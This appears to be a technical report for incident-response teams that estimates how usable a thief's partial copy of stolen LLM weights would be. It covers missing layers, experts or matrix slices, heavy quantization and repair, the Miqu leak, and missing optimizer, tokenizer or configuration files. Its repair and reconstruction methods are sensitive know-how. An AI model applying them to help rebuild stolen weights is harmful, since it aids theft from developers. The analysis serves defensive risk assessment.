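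The super experts are in the first few layers in all three model families for which Su and colleagues list positions: layers 1 to 3 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 3 and 4 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and layer 1 in Mixtral. A thief who lacked the first file or two of such a model might therefore lack all of them. If each expert instead had an independent one-in-four chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one of Qwen3-30B-A3B's three would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

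Losing one important expert can damage Mixtral more than losing many ordinary ones. Su and colleagues removed the one super expert among Mixtral's 256 experts, and its MMLU score fell from 67.8% to 42.5%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed 64 experts at random from Mixtral's instruction-tuned version, and its score fell only to 52.6%.

A model's super experts stay the same after post-training and across different kinds of text. A developer can therefore locate them once for each base model, using a tool from Su and colleagues. After a breach, the developer could check whether the stolen files include them.

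Perplexity is a poor guide to this kind of damage. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18 while it lost nearly all its ability to solve problems. In gpt-oss-20b, random loss of experts lowered perplexity from 126 to 41 while its maths got worse. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI training the router under strong pressure to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and the effect did not appear in Mixtral. An incident team testing a reconstructed fragment should measure its problem solving and coding as well as its perplexity.

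### Losing a slice of every matrix

The last kind of gap takes something from every layer. Training software that uses tensor parallelism commonly gives each GPU complete neurons (the units of the feed-forward block) and complete attention heads. A feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons,

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to the current token and wᵢ is the fixed vector it then adds. A thief with six of eight slices can compute three quarters of this sum in each layer. Every layer's correction is therefore incomplete, and each layer works from a vector that the errors of all the previous layers have already distorted.

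Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for such a thief in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They deleted a quarter of the neurons inside the experts of six models, and the models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. But they first measured every neuron's contribution on sample texts with the whole model running, then deleted those that contributed least.

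Ranking the neurons explains much of the pruning's success, because the important ones are concentrated in a few experts. Zhou and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons for each subject, such as maths or medicine, and found that a tenth of the experts held 53% to 84% of them. The lists for different subjects had only 8% to 13% of their neurons in common. A random cut of the same size would remove about a quarter of each subject's most important neurons, but the pruning spared nearly all of them. The pruning also removed neurons only from the experts, while a thief with missing slices would lack a quarter of the attention heads too.

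Hinostroza and colleagues tested a method called SliceGPT, which narrows every matrix in a model instead of deleting layers. Without healing, cutting LLaMA-3-8B by 25% this way reduced its MMLU score from 65.1% to 48.7% and its average over eight tests from 70.0% to 61.8%. SliceGPT also has an advantage that a thief with only part of the model lacks. It uses the whole model to calculate a rotation of the running vector that puts the least useful directions last, then cuts those off.

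The earlier test by Li, Xie and colleagues had the opposite result. Their attacker was missing about a third of the network, spread across every layer, and did hardly better than an attacker with no weights, even after training replacements for the missing parts on a few examples.

These three experiments come closest to testing a missing slice, but none deletes an arbitrary quarter of every matrix and measures how well the remaining model works. The two pruning results are probably too favourable to the thief because the deleted parts were carefully chosen, and the third experiment allowed very little repair. I expect an unrepaired model with missing slices to perform worse than one missing the same number of weights from a few late layers, because I think missing slices introduce error at every layer, while missing layers introduce it at a single junction.

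The damage is greater if the missing pieces split neurons instead of removing whole ones. Each neuron needs its row in one matrix and its column in another. If a thief is missing a quarter of the rows and a quarter of the columns, and these don't all belong to the same neurons, up to half of the neurons in the block are incomplete.

### Where pruning and theft differ

Pruning results give, in most respects, an optimistic picture of how well a thief's partial copy would work. An engineer pruning a model has all of it, and can run it on sample texts to find the least useful parts and keep the essential ones. Choosing what to delete, rather than deleting at random, left LLaMA-3-8B 27 percentage points higher on MMLU with a quarter of its layers gone, even after healing, and gpt-oss-20b 40 points higher on AIME with a quarter of its experts gone.

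Gromov and colleagues suggest a better form of healing, in which the engineer trains the pruned model to reproduce the running vector that the complete model has at the junction. A thief can't do this, because the missing layers produce those vectors.

Every pruning method described here also keeps the embedding and output matrices, which the model can't work without. A thief may lack either one, since they are usually in the first and last files. Some models use one matrix for both jobs, so the thief needs only that one. In other models, a thief missing either matrix has to train a replacement before the model will run, even though the missing matrix may be only 1% or 2% of the weights.

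In one respect, pruning studies understate how good a model the thief could get. Engineers prune to get a smaller model, so they close the gap, heal the junction and use as little compute as possible. None of the studies described here filled the gap with new layers or experts and trained them. A thief with a data centre could do that and end up with a better model than healing gives. The main unknown is how much training the new layers would need.

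### An 80-layer model with a quarter of its weights missing

If a thief has three quarters of the weights of an 80-layer model, the compute needed to restore the missing weights depends partly on where in the model they are. In ordinary training, each layer does three jobs for every token, and each job takes roughly the same compute. The layer computes its output, passes the error signal back to the layer before it, and works out how to change its own weights. Counting each job as one unit of work, the 80 layers take 240 units per token.

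A thief who keeps the stolen weights fixed and trains only the missing ones avoids some of that work. If layers 61 to 80 are missing, all 80 layers still compute their outputs, but only the last 20 need an error signal and weight changes, so the total is 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 units. If layers 1 to 20 are missing, the error signal has to travel back through all 80 layers, so the total is 80 + 80 + 20 = 180. If a quarter of every matrix is missing, the total is also about 180.

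| Missing | Where the model breaks | Training work per token, compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 61–80 | One junction near the end, plus the final layer | 50% |
| Layers 1–20 | One junction at the start, which affects every later layer | 75% |
| A quarter of every matrix | All 80 layers | 75% |

The recovery cost ratio is this percentage multiplied by the amount of text the new weights need, as a share of the original training text. The ratio would be 0.05 if the late layers needed a tenth as much text as the original training, and 0.5 if they needed the same amount. Training the stolen weights along with the new ones might reduce the amount of text needed, but each token would then take as much compute as in ordinary training.

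**Losing twenty late layers** is the best case for the thief, provided the 80th layer survived. The closest measurement to losing layers 60 to 79 is on Llama-2-70B, which has the same depth. With this many layers removed, it kept its MMLU score after a healing run on one GPU, but its reasoning scores fell. If the files were transferred in order and the transfer was interrupted, the 80th layer would also be missing, often along with the output matrix, and no similarly small repair would work. In an experiment by Li, Xie and colleagues, an attacker who lacked only LLaMA2-7B's last layer and output stage recovered very little of its maths ability.

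If the first 20 layers are missing, the embeddings go straight into layer 21, which was trained only on vectors that 20 layers had already processed. Gromov and colleagues found that deleting early layers of Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU score more than deleting the layers they had chosen to remove. In a mixture-of-experts model, the missing layers would probably include every super expert. The model would probably produce incoherent text until replacement layers had been trained substantially, which takes 50% more compute per token than training replacements for late layers.

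**Loss of a quarter of every matrix.** If the missing slices hold complete neurons and heads, the model can run, but models cut this way have scored well only when engineers chose which neurons to remove. The thief also has to train new weights in 80 places at once, and the new weights in each place have to fit the surviving weights around them. I expect this case to be the most expensive of the three to repair fully, though the experiments so far can't confirm it.

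## Whether a small transfer means a small loss

The experiments in the previous section deleted weights, but a copy of a model can also be small because it stores each weight less precisely. Such a copy still has every layer and expert, so an incident team that compares the number of bytes stolen with the size of the checkpoint could mistake the theft of a whole model for the theft of a fiftieth of it.

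Engineers quantize their own models, storing each parameter in fewer bits, so that the models run faster and on cheaper hardware. How much a thief gains from a small transfer depends on how few bits per parameter a copy can have and still do most of what the original did.

### How a weight can take up less than two bits

The simplest method rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), a Microsoft study, uses a 2-bit format that stores each weight as −2, −1, 0 or 1 and multiplies it by a scale shared by 128 neighbouring weights. With a scale of 0.03, the weights 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01 become 0.03, −0.03 and 0. The scale takes 16 bits, so each weight takes 2 + 16/128 = 2.125 bits.

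Storing each weight as one of three values takes about 1.6 bits per weight, and compression can reduce this if one value is very common. *QMoE* (2023) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in which nearly 90% of the weights became zero after rounding to three values. The paper's file format replaces runs of mostly zero weights with short codes and takes about 0.8 bits per weight.

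Brown and colleagues used codebooks, which are lists of typical short groups of weights. Their method replaces each group of weights in the model with the number of the closest codebook entry. If a group has eight weights and the codebook has 256 entries, the entry number takes 8 bits, or one bit per weight. Further passes can encode the remaining errors but use more bits.

They then turned the entries back into ordinary weights and repaired the model by fine-tuning it on public web text and then on a public set of instructions. The repair can change every weight freely because a thief, unlike a company that compresses a model to run it cheaply, doesn't need the model to stay compressed.

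### What survived at one bit per weight

Brown and colleagues tested two small open models. Qwen2-1.5B had a repair budget of 1 billion tokens and Qwen2-7B only 50 million. The perplexity column comes from the error they report on C4, a collection of web text. (Their own table labels the smallest copies "low compression", which is easy to misread.)

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU after repair | Perplexity on web text |
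|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 1 | 56.5 | 27 |
| Compressed | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 28 |
| Compressed | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 40 |
| Compressed | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 72 |
| Random weights, same repair | n/a | n/a | 25.6 | 433 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 1 | 70.5 | 13 |
| Compressed | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 17 |
| Compressed | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 24 |
| Compressed | 1.5 | 10.7 | 48.5 | 25 |
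| Random weights, same repair | n/a | n/a | 27.4 | 403 |

In the control rows, where the repair started from random weights, the models scored about as well as guessing. The repair alone therefore taught them almost nothing that the exam tests, so the ability of the repaired copies came from the compressed weights.

The repair also used only a billion tokens, roughly one part in 7,000 of the 7 trillion or so on which Alibaba trained Qwen2. If each token takes about the same compute to train on, a thief with the 1.15-bit copy would use 0.014% of the original compute and have a model 1.6 points weaker on MMLU. That figure isn't quite a recovery cost ratio, because even the 2.03-bit copy falls outside the perplexity tolerance that Long and colleagues gave as an example.

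Qwen2-7B lost more at comparable sizes, probably in part because its repair budget was a twentieth as large. For that model, the codebooks and repair helped mainly at the lowest setting. AQLM, an existing method designed for running models efficiently, scored about the same as the paper's method at 2.26 bits (60.3) and 3.01 bits (65.6), but only 34.0 at 1.5 bits.

### The sixteen-fold and 160-fold claims

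The paper's abstract claims 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The 16-fold figure refers to the 1.15-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression. The claim of minimal trade-offs for this copy relies on MMLU. On web text, its perplexity was about 50% higher than the original's, which is hard to call minimal.

No task score supports the upper end, a hundred-fold reduction, which would leave 0.16 bits per parameter. The smallest copy with an MMLU score had 0.58 bits per parameter and had lost 8 points. Brown and colleagues assume a 32-fold reduction, to 0.5 bits, when they estimate how long a theft would take, and they claim only "nontrivial" performance at that level. They also compressed Pythia-70M, a tiny model, across a wide range. According to the main text, its performance begins to fall away at around 0.1 bits, but the figure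 caption gives 0.5 to 0.6.

The most alarming figure is 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would fit the 70-billion-parameter model into less than 1 GB. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations on Llama 3. They instead measured the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which was very low.

Weight error is a poor substitute for testing a model on a task. It depends on how large the weights were to begin with. If a matrix's weights are all around 0.01, replacing every one with zero destroys the matrix but gives an average squared error of only 0.0001. Error can also rise while ability improves. In Sukthanker and Cameron's results on Qwen3-1.7B, a step that adjusts only the shared scales raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 14.8% to 47.5%, while the relative weight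 error rose from 0.386 to 0.393. The 160-fold claim is therefore a hypothesis about Llama-3-70B that nobody appears to have tested on a task.

### Larger models and harder tests

No one seems to have published a replication of the codebook experiment, but several groups have since compressed larger models to similar sizes. Sukthanker and Cameron's study is the most useful because it covers three sizes of one model family and tests them on hard mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original, their compressed copy, and the smallest 2-bit file of the same model they found online.

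| Model | Original size | Their copy | MATH-500: original, their copy, smallest published file | AIME: original, their copy, smallest published file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.44 GB | 0.52 GB | 91.2, 73.0, 1.0 | 41.4, 12.3, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 GB | 2.08 GB | 96.9, 92.2, 35.2 | 71.2, 46.9, 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5 GB | 3.74 GB | 97.5, 94.8, 85.2 (MATH-500 only) | 73.6, 57.7, not given here |

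The larger models lost less. *MC#* (2025) found the same trend across three sizes of DeepSeek-VL2, a mixture-of-experts model that handles images and text. A frontier model is far larger than any of these, so a 2-bit copy of one might lose even less, though that is an extrapolation.

The published files were all larger than Sukthanker and Cameron's copies and much worse, so the same number of bytes can hold a capable model or a nearly useless one. Multiple-choice exams can hide the difference. In one set of Qwen3-1.7B variants, average scores on seven such tests stayed within about a point, but MATH-500 scores ranged from 28% to 43%. One compressed copy had slightly lower (better) perplexity on Wikipedia text than the original, partly because its repair included Wikipedia, but solved fewer than half as many MATH-500 problems. The copy completed its reasoning on 70% of attempts, compared with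 99% for the original. Brown and colleagues' MMLU scores may therefore understate what their copies had lost.

Sukthanker and Cameron's results may understate how well a thief could repair a stolen model, because their copies have to stay at about two bits per weight, while a thief can repair at full precision. But the results may also overstate it, because the repair involved training the copies to imitate the original model, which a thief who has only the compressed copy can't do.

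NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a similar repair on a bigger model. NVIDIA first cut a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion by removing and narrowing experts. It then shrank the file from 148 GB to 22.1 GB by storing the experts at about 2 bits per weight and most other parts at 4 to 9. Training on 26 billion tokens against the full-precision model recovered much of the performance lost in the second step. Scores still fell from 88.8 to 86.4 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), from 53.9 to 51.0 on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), and from 70.0 to 66.8 on BrowseComp (web research). Factual recall suffered most, falling from 21.8 to 16.9 on AA-Omniscience. For many purposes, the 22 GB file is about as useful as the 148 GB one.

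A thief would get a copy of that quality by stealing one the developer had made. Methods that only decide how precisely to store each expert have done worse on mixture-of-experts models. *GEMQ* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 54.9 on MMLU at full precision, 47.4 at an average of 2.5 bits per expert weight and 28.6 at 2 bits, which is close to guessing. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 6.3 to 7.3. For Mixtral-8x7B, *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports a drop from 67.9 to 61.6 at 2.75 bits and to 50.3 at 2 bits.

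Below 2 bits, *ProQuant* (2026) reports the best result of this kind. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 67.3 over six tests at 1.5 bits, compared with 80.9 at full precision. Two rival methods at 2.5 bits kept the model's score above 93 on GSM8K, which tests easy arithmetic, but cut its score on the harder MATH-500 from 95.4 to 51.8 and 39.8.

There is little evidence at the scale of a frontier model. *QMoE* covers a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is an old model that fills gaps in text, and the paper measures prediction error. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, a roughly 3-bit copy of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, scored 77.3% on Aider's polyglot programming test. The copy is capable, but its score alone doesn't show how much it lost.

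### Some of the bits of some of the weights

Compressing a model involves choosing which information to keep. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) instead tested what an attacker could do with a leak of only some of the bits in a model's weights. The models were image classifiers with 8-bit weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the network's design and had 4,096 labelled images (about 8% of the training set), along with the top bit of roughly 90% of the weights. Those bits make up about 11.5% of the model's bits, or 0.9 bits per weight.

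Knowing a weight's top bit halves the range in which the weight can lie. Rakin and colleagues started each weight whose top bit they had stolen in the middle of its remaining range and added a penalty during training that kept it near that point. Their copy of ResNet-18 was 88.7% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the victim model and 72.7% for a copy trained on the same images without any stolen bits. For VGG-11, which has twelve times as many weights, the stolen bits raised accuracy less, from 70.9% to 79.8%, compared with 90.0% for the victim model.

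The copy's value did not rise in proportion to the number of stolen bits. With the top bits of about half the weights, the ResNet-18 copy reached only 77.0% accuracy. But the fuller leak was almost as useful as the whole model for designing images that fool the victim. Images designed on that copy cut the victim's accuracy to 2.2%, while images designed on the copy without stolen bits left it at 62.6%. The models tested were small classifiers, and no similar experiment on a large language model appears to exist.

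### The Mistral leak of January 2024

One reduced-precision copy of a commercial model has already leaked. In January 2024, a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on the forum 4chan, and users suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" (Dataconomy, 2024). Mistral had retrained this model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work with a few selected customers, as VentureBeat also reported.

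Users immediately ran and tested the copy. The Decoder reported that in most early community tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model. In some it beat Mistral Medium, the company's best commercial model, and in one it beat every language model except GPT-4. These tests were informal, but like the experiments, they showed that a model can remain usable at reduced precision.

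The model's age limited the damage. Mensch said it was old and that the company had distributed it "quite openly", so a competitor learned little from it. A leak of the same number of bits from a new, unreleased model would have harmed Mistral far more. A watermark may help a company find out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't reduce what the copy can do.

### What 250 GB could contain

At 2 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 250 GB, which is an eighth of their size at 16 bits and about 2% of the 12 TB training checkpoint described earlier.

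| Bits per parameter | Whole model | Share of the 12 TB checkpoint | Nearest evidence on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 17% | The original |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4% | Common in commercial use |
| 2 | 250 GB | 2% | A well-made copy keeps most reasoning; a poor one may keep little |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.2% | Nearly full MMLU score after repair, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 0.6% | MMLU down 8 points after repair, on the same model |
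| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 0.1% | Weight error only |

Real files come close to these sizes. *Kimi K2.5*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, lists the trillion-parameter model at 600 GB as released and 240 GB in a "1.8-bit" version. The labels are unreliable, though. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists a "2-bit" version of the next model at 350 GB, or 2.8 bits per parameter, because the most sensitive layers keep higher precision. It is safer for a team to divide the file size by the number of parameters than to rely on the label.

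A transfer of 250 GB could hold the whole model at 2 bits per weight, ten of its 80 layers at 16 bits, or part of the optimizer's averages and no weights. The size of the transfer doesn't show which of these was taken, but the file headers will if the team knows which files the intruder copied. The most serious case is a compressed version that the developer made to cut serving costs or to run on a customer's machines, because its engineers have already used the full model to repair the damage from compression.

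If the team knows only how much data left, it needs to find out whether the intruder could read all the weights and run programs where they were stored. Compressing a large model takes a lot of computation, which Brown and colleagues leave out of their risk estimate, so unexplained use of those machines would be a sign that the intruder compressed the weights. If the intruder had that access, the team should assume that the 250 GB contained the whole model until it finds otherwise. Training a model so that its weights compress badly would make little difference, since Brown and colleagues' attempt made compression only 3% to 10% more costly.

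A transfer can still be too small to give the thief a useful copy. Taking 20 GB from the same model would allow 0.16 bits per parameter, far below any level at which a published copy of a language model has passed a test of ability. A developer can measure the threshold for its own model by compressing the weights to the size of the transfer, training the copy on public text to repair it for as long as the suspected thief could pay for, and testing it on hard problems.

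## Whether missing optimizer state, tokenizer or configuration files matter

A thief who has every weight at full precision loses almost nothing by lacking the optimizer state, even though it makes up most of a training checkpoint. The thief does need the tokenizer to give the model a prompt and the configuration to run it, though these files usually take up only a few megabytes. Their absence protects the developer mainly if their contents were secret.

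### What happens when Adam's averages restart at zero

Optimizer state plays no part in producing text, so it matters only to someone who wants to train the model further. At each step Adam updates its two running averages, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Each step then moves the weight by about η · m/√v, where η is the learning rate (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Trajectory*). Late in a run, a weight's gradient keeps changing sign from one batch of text to the next. Positive and negative values largely cancel in m but not in v, so the weight moves by much less than η. If the gradients were pure noise and β₁ were 0.9, a typical move would be about 0.23η.

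Without the saved state, both averages start again at zero. Adam corrects for this at the start of a run, which makes the first move η, or about four times the typical one. If the step counter carries on from the old run, the correction has no effect and the first move is (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times η. That is 3.2η with the standard β₂ of 0.999, but only 0.45η with a β₂ of 0.95, a common choice for language models. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes this cold start in a method that deletes weights and grows new ones during training. The new weights move too far and the loss rises, though it can recover as the averages build up again.

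Engineers can reduce the jump with a warm-up, which starts with a tiny learning rate and raises it gradually. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) grows a model from three layers to six, then nine, and clears Adam's averages and repeats the warm-up each time it adds layers. A thief who filled a gap with new layers would be in much the same position.

### What training without the old state costs

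The cleanest comparison of training with and without a saved optimizer state comes from Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They took a model with 405 million weights, already trained on 300 billion tokens, and trained it on 40 billion more, once with its optimizer state and once without. The two runs differed slightly at first but reached similar loss, and Ibrahim and colleagues attributed the remaining difference to chance.

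They expected this because the old averages fade quickly. They write that with β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.95, the saved values contribute less than 0.0044% of the current averages after 1,000 steps. About 200 steps are enough, since 0.95²⁰⁰ is already 0.0035%. With β₂ at 0.999, the saved values last longer and still have more than a third of the weight in v, the average of squared gradients, after 1,000 steps.

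Ibrahim and colleagues dropped the optimizer state in all their other experiments, on models of up to 10 billion weights, because developers of open models rarely publish it. The 10-billion-weight model still matched one trained from scratch on the old and new text together. People who build on open models normally start without the optimizer state. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a group that continued training Llama 2 on plant-science text, and the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 also began as Llama 2.

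A thief does not have to use the developer's optimizer to continue training. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) continued pre-training two small public models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, with several optimizers, and those based on Muon reached the lowest perplexity.

Unusually, BigScience published BLOOM's optimizer states. The public folder, *bloom-optimizer-states*, contains 2.51 TB of files from step 95,000 of training. If someone without those files needed 1,000 steps to rebuild the optimizer's running averages, that would be about 1% of the steps BLOOM had taken by then, and the model would also be learning during those steps.

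There is little evidence that losing the optimizer state seriously harms further training. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for saving checkpoints layer by layer, warns of "large spikes or noisy updates" when training resumes without the state, but as background rather than as a finding. Kroonen AI's *The Optimizer State Bug*, one person's blog post, reports that the loss rose from about 1.1 to 1.3 to about 2.0 to 2.5 after a fault in the resume code dropped the state. The post argues that the run then drifted towards a worse result over about 500 steps, but there was no second run with the state intact for comparison.

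Several results point the other way:

- Kim trained a model of 31 million weights for 5,000 steps and then for 2,500 more. It ended at a perplexity of 23.27 with a fresh optimizer and 23.92 with the old state. The fresh runs also restarted the learning-rate schedule, which may explain the gap.
- *MISA* (2025) describes a method that saves memory by training only some layers at a time and clears their optimizer state at each switch. Keeping the state made no significant difference when fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B, and made perplexity worse in pre-training, which the researchers could not fully explain.
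- *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that deliberate resets help when engineers store the averages themselves at low precision.

A thief might also have optimizer state that matches only some of the layers. In a similar test, Kim gave a model optimizer averages that no longer matched the weights in the deeper half of its layers. The model's final perplexity was about 0.003 worse than with matching averages in every layer.

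The weights can cause more trouble than the missing optimizer state. Doubling a query matrix and halving the matching key matrix leaves every output the same, but Adam's steps are then too small for the doubled matrix and too large for the halved one. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices throughout a model of 123.8 million weights and continued training with a fresh optimizer. The rescaled model's loss was almost unchanged at the restart, but it finished at a perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for an untouched copy. A developer could rescale its weights on purpose to hinder a thief, but it would gain little, because the thief could even out the sizes of the paired matrices with little compute. When Kim did this, the final perplexity was 20.85.

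Missing optimizer state matters only to a thief who wants to continue pre-training, not to one who wants to run or fine-tune the model. The thief who continues pre-training is most likely a well-equipped laboratory, for which a few hundred unstable training steps would be a minor setback.

### A model that reads and writes only numbers

Without the tokenizer, a thief can run a model but can't translate between text and the token numbers it uses, because the weights contain no list of what each number stands for. A chat model's tokenizer files also define the special tokens that mark the start of a user's message or a tool call, which the model learns to rely on in post-training.

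The thief can often download a missing tokenizer. Developers of open-weight models publish it with the weights, and OpenAI has published the tokenizers of several commercial models in its open-source library tiktoken. Developers also tend to reuse a tokenizer across a family of models, so an unreleased flagship may share one with a small model that is already public. The incident team should be able to find out from colleagues whether the stolen model's tokenizer is public.

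If the tokenizer is secret, the thief has to reconstruct it or give the model a new one. Researchers have studied how to replace a tokenizer for other reasons, such as adapting a model to another language. Each token in the new vocabulary needs a row in the embedding matrix. Two older methods, WECHSEL and FOCUS, set each new row to a weighted average of the old rows for related tokens. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) found that such heuristics fall short in many cases, and instead trained a second network to predict the new rows. This closed the performance gap with the original model "to a large extent", and further training on fewer than a billion tokens narrowed it more.

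*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) avoids training by building each new token's embedding as a combination of those of a few tokens that both vocabularies share. This method preserved performance far better than filling the new embeddings with zeros or an average. Crude replacements can badly damage question answering and reasoning, especially when the two tokenizers split numbers differently.

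These methods all use the text of the old tokens, and a thief who had that text would not need a new tokenizer. But they show that a model's layers can work with a different token list, so the old list is not essential to what the layers have learned.

A thief without the old list could train new embedding and output matrices from scratch and keep the layers fixed. By the earlier count for an 80-layer model, keeping the layers fixed reduces the compute per token to about two thirds of that in ordinary training. If the new matrices needed 100 billion tokens, a hundred times the extra training in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, and the original model had trained on 7 trillion, the recovery cost ratio would be about 0.01. The 100 billion is a guess, and the repaired model would probably also need some post-training to learn the new special tokens.

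A thief may also be able to recover part of the original tokenizer's list, which resembles a substitution cipher because each number always stands for the same piece of text. The model's predictions show which numbers tend to follow which, and rows for related words tend to lie close together in the embedding matrix. A secret tokenizer might therefore not stay secret from a capable thief, but the work on tokenizer transfer doesn't test this, so the effort required is unknown.

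A missing tokenizer matters most to a thief with little machine-learning experience who wants to use the model straight away. Without the tokenizer, a thief also can't look for traces of the training data in the embedding matrix.

### What tensor shapes show and what they hide

The program may stop with an error if a configuration setting is missing, but if a setting is wrong, it may run without an error and produce nonsense.

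A thief without the configuration file can recover many of its settings from the tensors' names and shapes. The shape of the embedding matrix gives the vocabulary size and the model's width, and the layer numbers in the tensor names give the layer count.

| Setting | What the tensors show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | Its width, and whether it has a gate, which adds a third matrix | Which activation function it uses |
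| Attention heads | The total width of all heads together | In many designs, how many heads share that width |
| Word order | A learned position table, if there is one | The constants of methods that store no table |
| Normalisation | Whether it has learned weights, and how many | Small constants, and sometimes whether it comes before or after a block |
| Experts | How many there are in each layer | How many run for each token, and how the model weights their outputs |

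Head count is the simplest example of a setting that the weight shapes don't determine. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) uses a small language model with a width of 384, in which the query, key, value and output matrices are all 384 by 384. The instructions for analysing the weights have to state that the model has six heads of 64 numbers each, because eight heads of 48 or three of 128 would give the same shapes. BLOOM's width of 14,336 can be divided evenly by 24 different head counts. But designers usually choose heads of 64 or 128 numbers, which leaves 224 or 112 heads, and BLOOM has 112.

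In some newer designs, the matrix shapes show a little more. One of Kim's models, also 384 wide, has six query heads that share two key and value heads of 64 numbers each, so the key matrix is a third as wide as the query matrix. That ratio shows that three query heads share each key head, but not whether the model has three query heads of 128 numbers, six of 64 or twelve of 32.

The shapes of a model's weight tensors don't reveal the constants it uses to represent word order. BLOOM uses a method called ALiBi, which weakens attention to distant tokens by fixed amounts and stores no tensor. Many later models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, at rates set by a constant called the base. In a head of 64 numbers, one of the middle pairs rotates by 1 radian over 100 tokens if the base is 10,000, but by 0.1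 radians if it is a million. Models with both bases exist, and a thief who chose the wrong one would distort the comparison between queries and keys in every attention layer.

Settings that don't affect the shapes of the weight tensors may still be detectable from the weights' values. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) trained 16,000 small image networks with different settings, saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights, and trained other networks to infer the settings from those snapshots. The study measured how strongly each setting shows in the weights, but only for small image classifiers.

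### How large the remaining search is

The search for missing configuration values is small for a model of a familiar type. Suppose a thief has four plausible head counts, ten position constants, four activation functions, three placements of the normalisation and eight possible numbers of experts per token. That makes 4 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 3,840 combinations. At one minute per test, trying them all would take 64 hours on a machine that could run the model. A badly wrong combination produces high perplexity on ordinary text. A slightly wrong constant might do too little damage for the thief to notice, which would leave the copy a little worse than the original.

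A missing configuration is a bigger obstacle to a thief who also lacks some of the weights, because searching for the right settings depends on having a nearly complete model. If twenty layers are missing, perplexity is high even with the right settings, so a correct guess is harder to recognise.

Guessing the missing settings also depends on having the names and shapes of the matrices. Safetensors files contain them, but the flattened training formats described earlier may keep them in a separate metadata file. A thief with only the flattened numbers would first have to work out where each matrix begins and ends. For a checkpoint in such a format, the incident team should check whether the thief took the metadata file as well as the configuration.

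An unpublished architecture is a greater obstacle, because the thief has to work out what calculation the model performs instead of choosing values from a list. A model with a new type of attention may contain matrices that no public software can use. Descriptive tensor names and knowledge of the research behind the design would help. RAND suggests that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights, but this is a judgement, not a test result. A thief who has also stolen the developer's code does not need to infer the architecture.

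A thief who can train the model further may need only an approximately correct configuration. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how Marin, an open laboratory, changed the architecture of a 32-billion-weight model in the middle of a training run. Persistent loss spikes had appeared around step 70,000, and several remedies, including rebuilding the optimizer state, had failed. Marin then resolved the problem by adding a step that normalises the queries and keys before the model compares them. The loss rose briefly and returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens, or about 0.14% of a 7-trillion-token run. A model of that size can therefore adapt to at least one change in its design. But Marin had the rest of the design right, and a thief who had misunderstood the attention mechanism itself could face a much longer repair.

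Both the tokenizer and the configuration appear twice in the table because the effect of losing them depends on what is already public.

| File | Effect of its absence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | None on running or fine-tuning the model. Further pre-training may be rough for a few hundred steps. | Good for small models: a direct comparison at 405 million weights and successful training without the state at 10 billion. Nothing comparable at frontier scale. |
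| Tokenizer, already public | None | Strong, once the team has confirmed that the public version is the same one |
| Tokenizer, secret | The thief can't use the model for text until they rebuild or replace the tokenizer. | Weak. Published replacement methods assume that the old tokenizer is known. |
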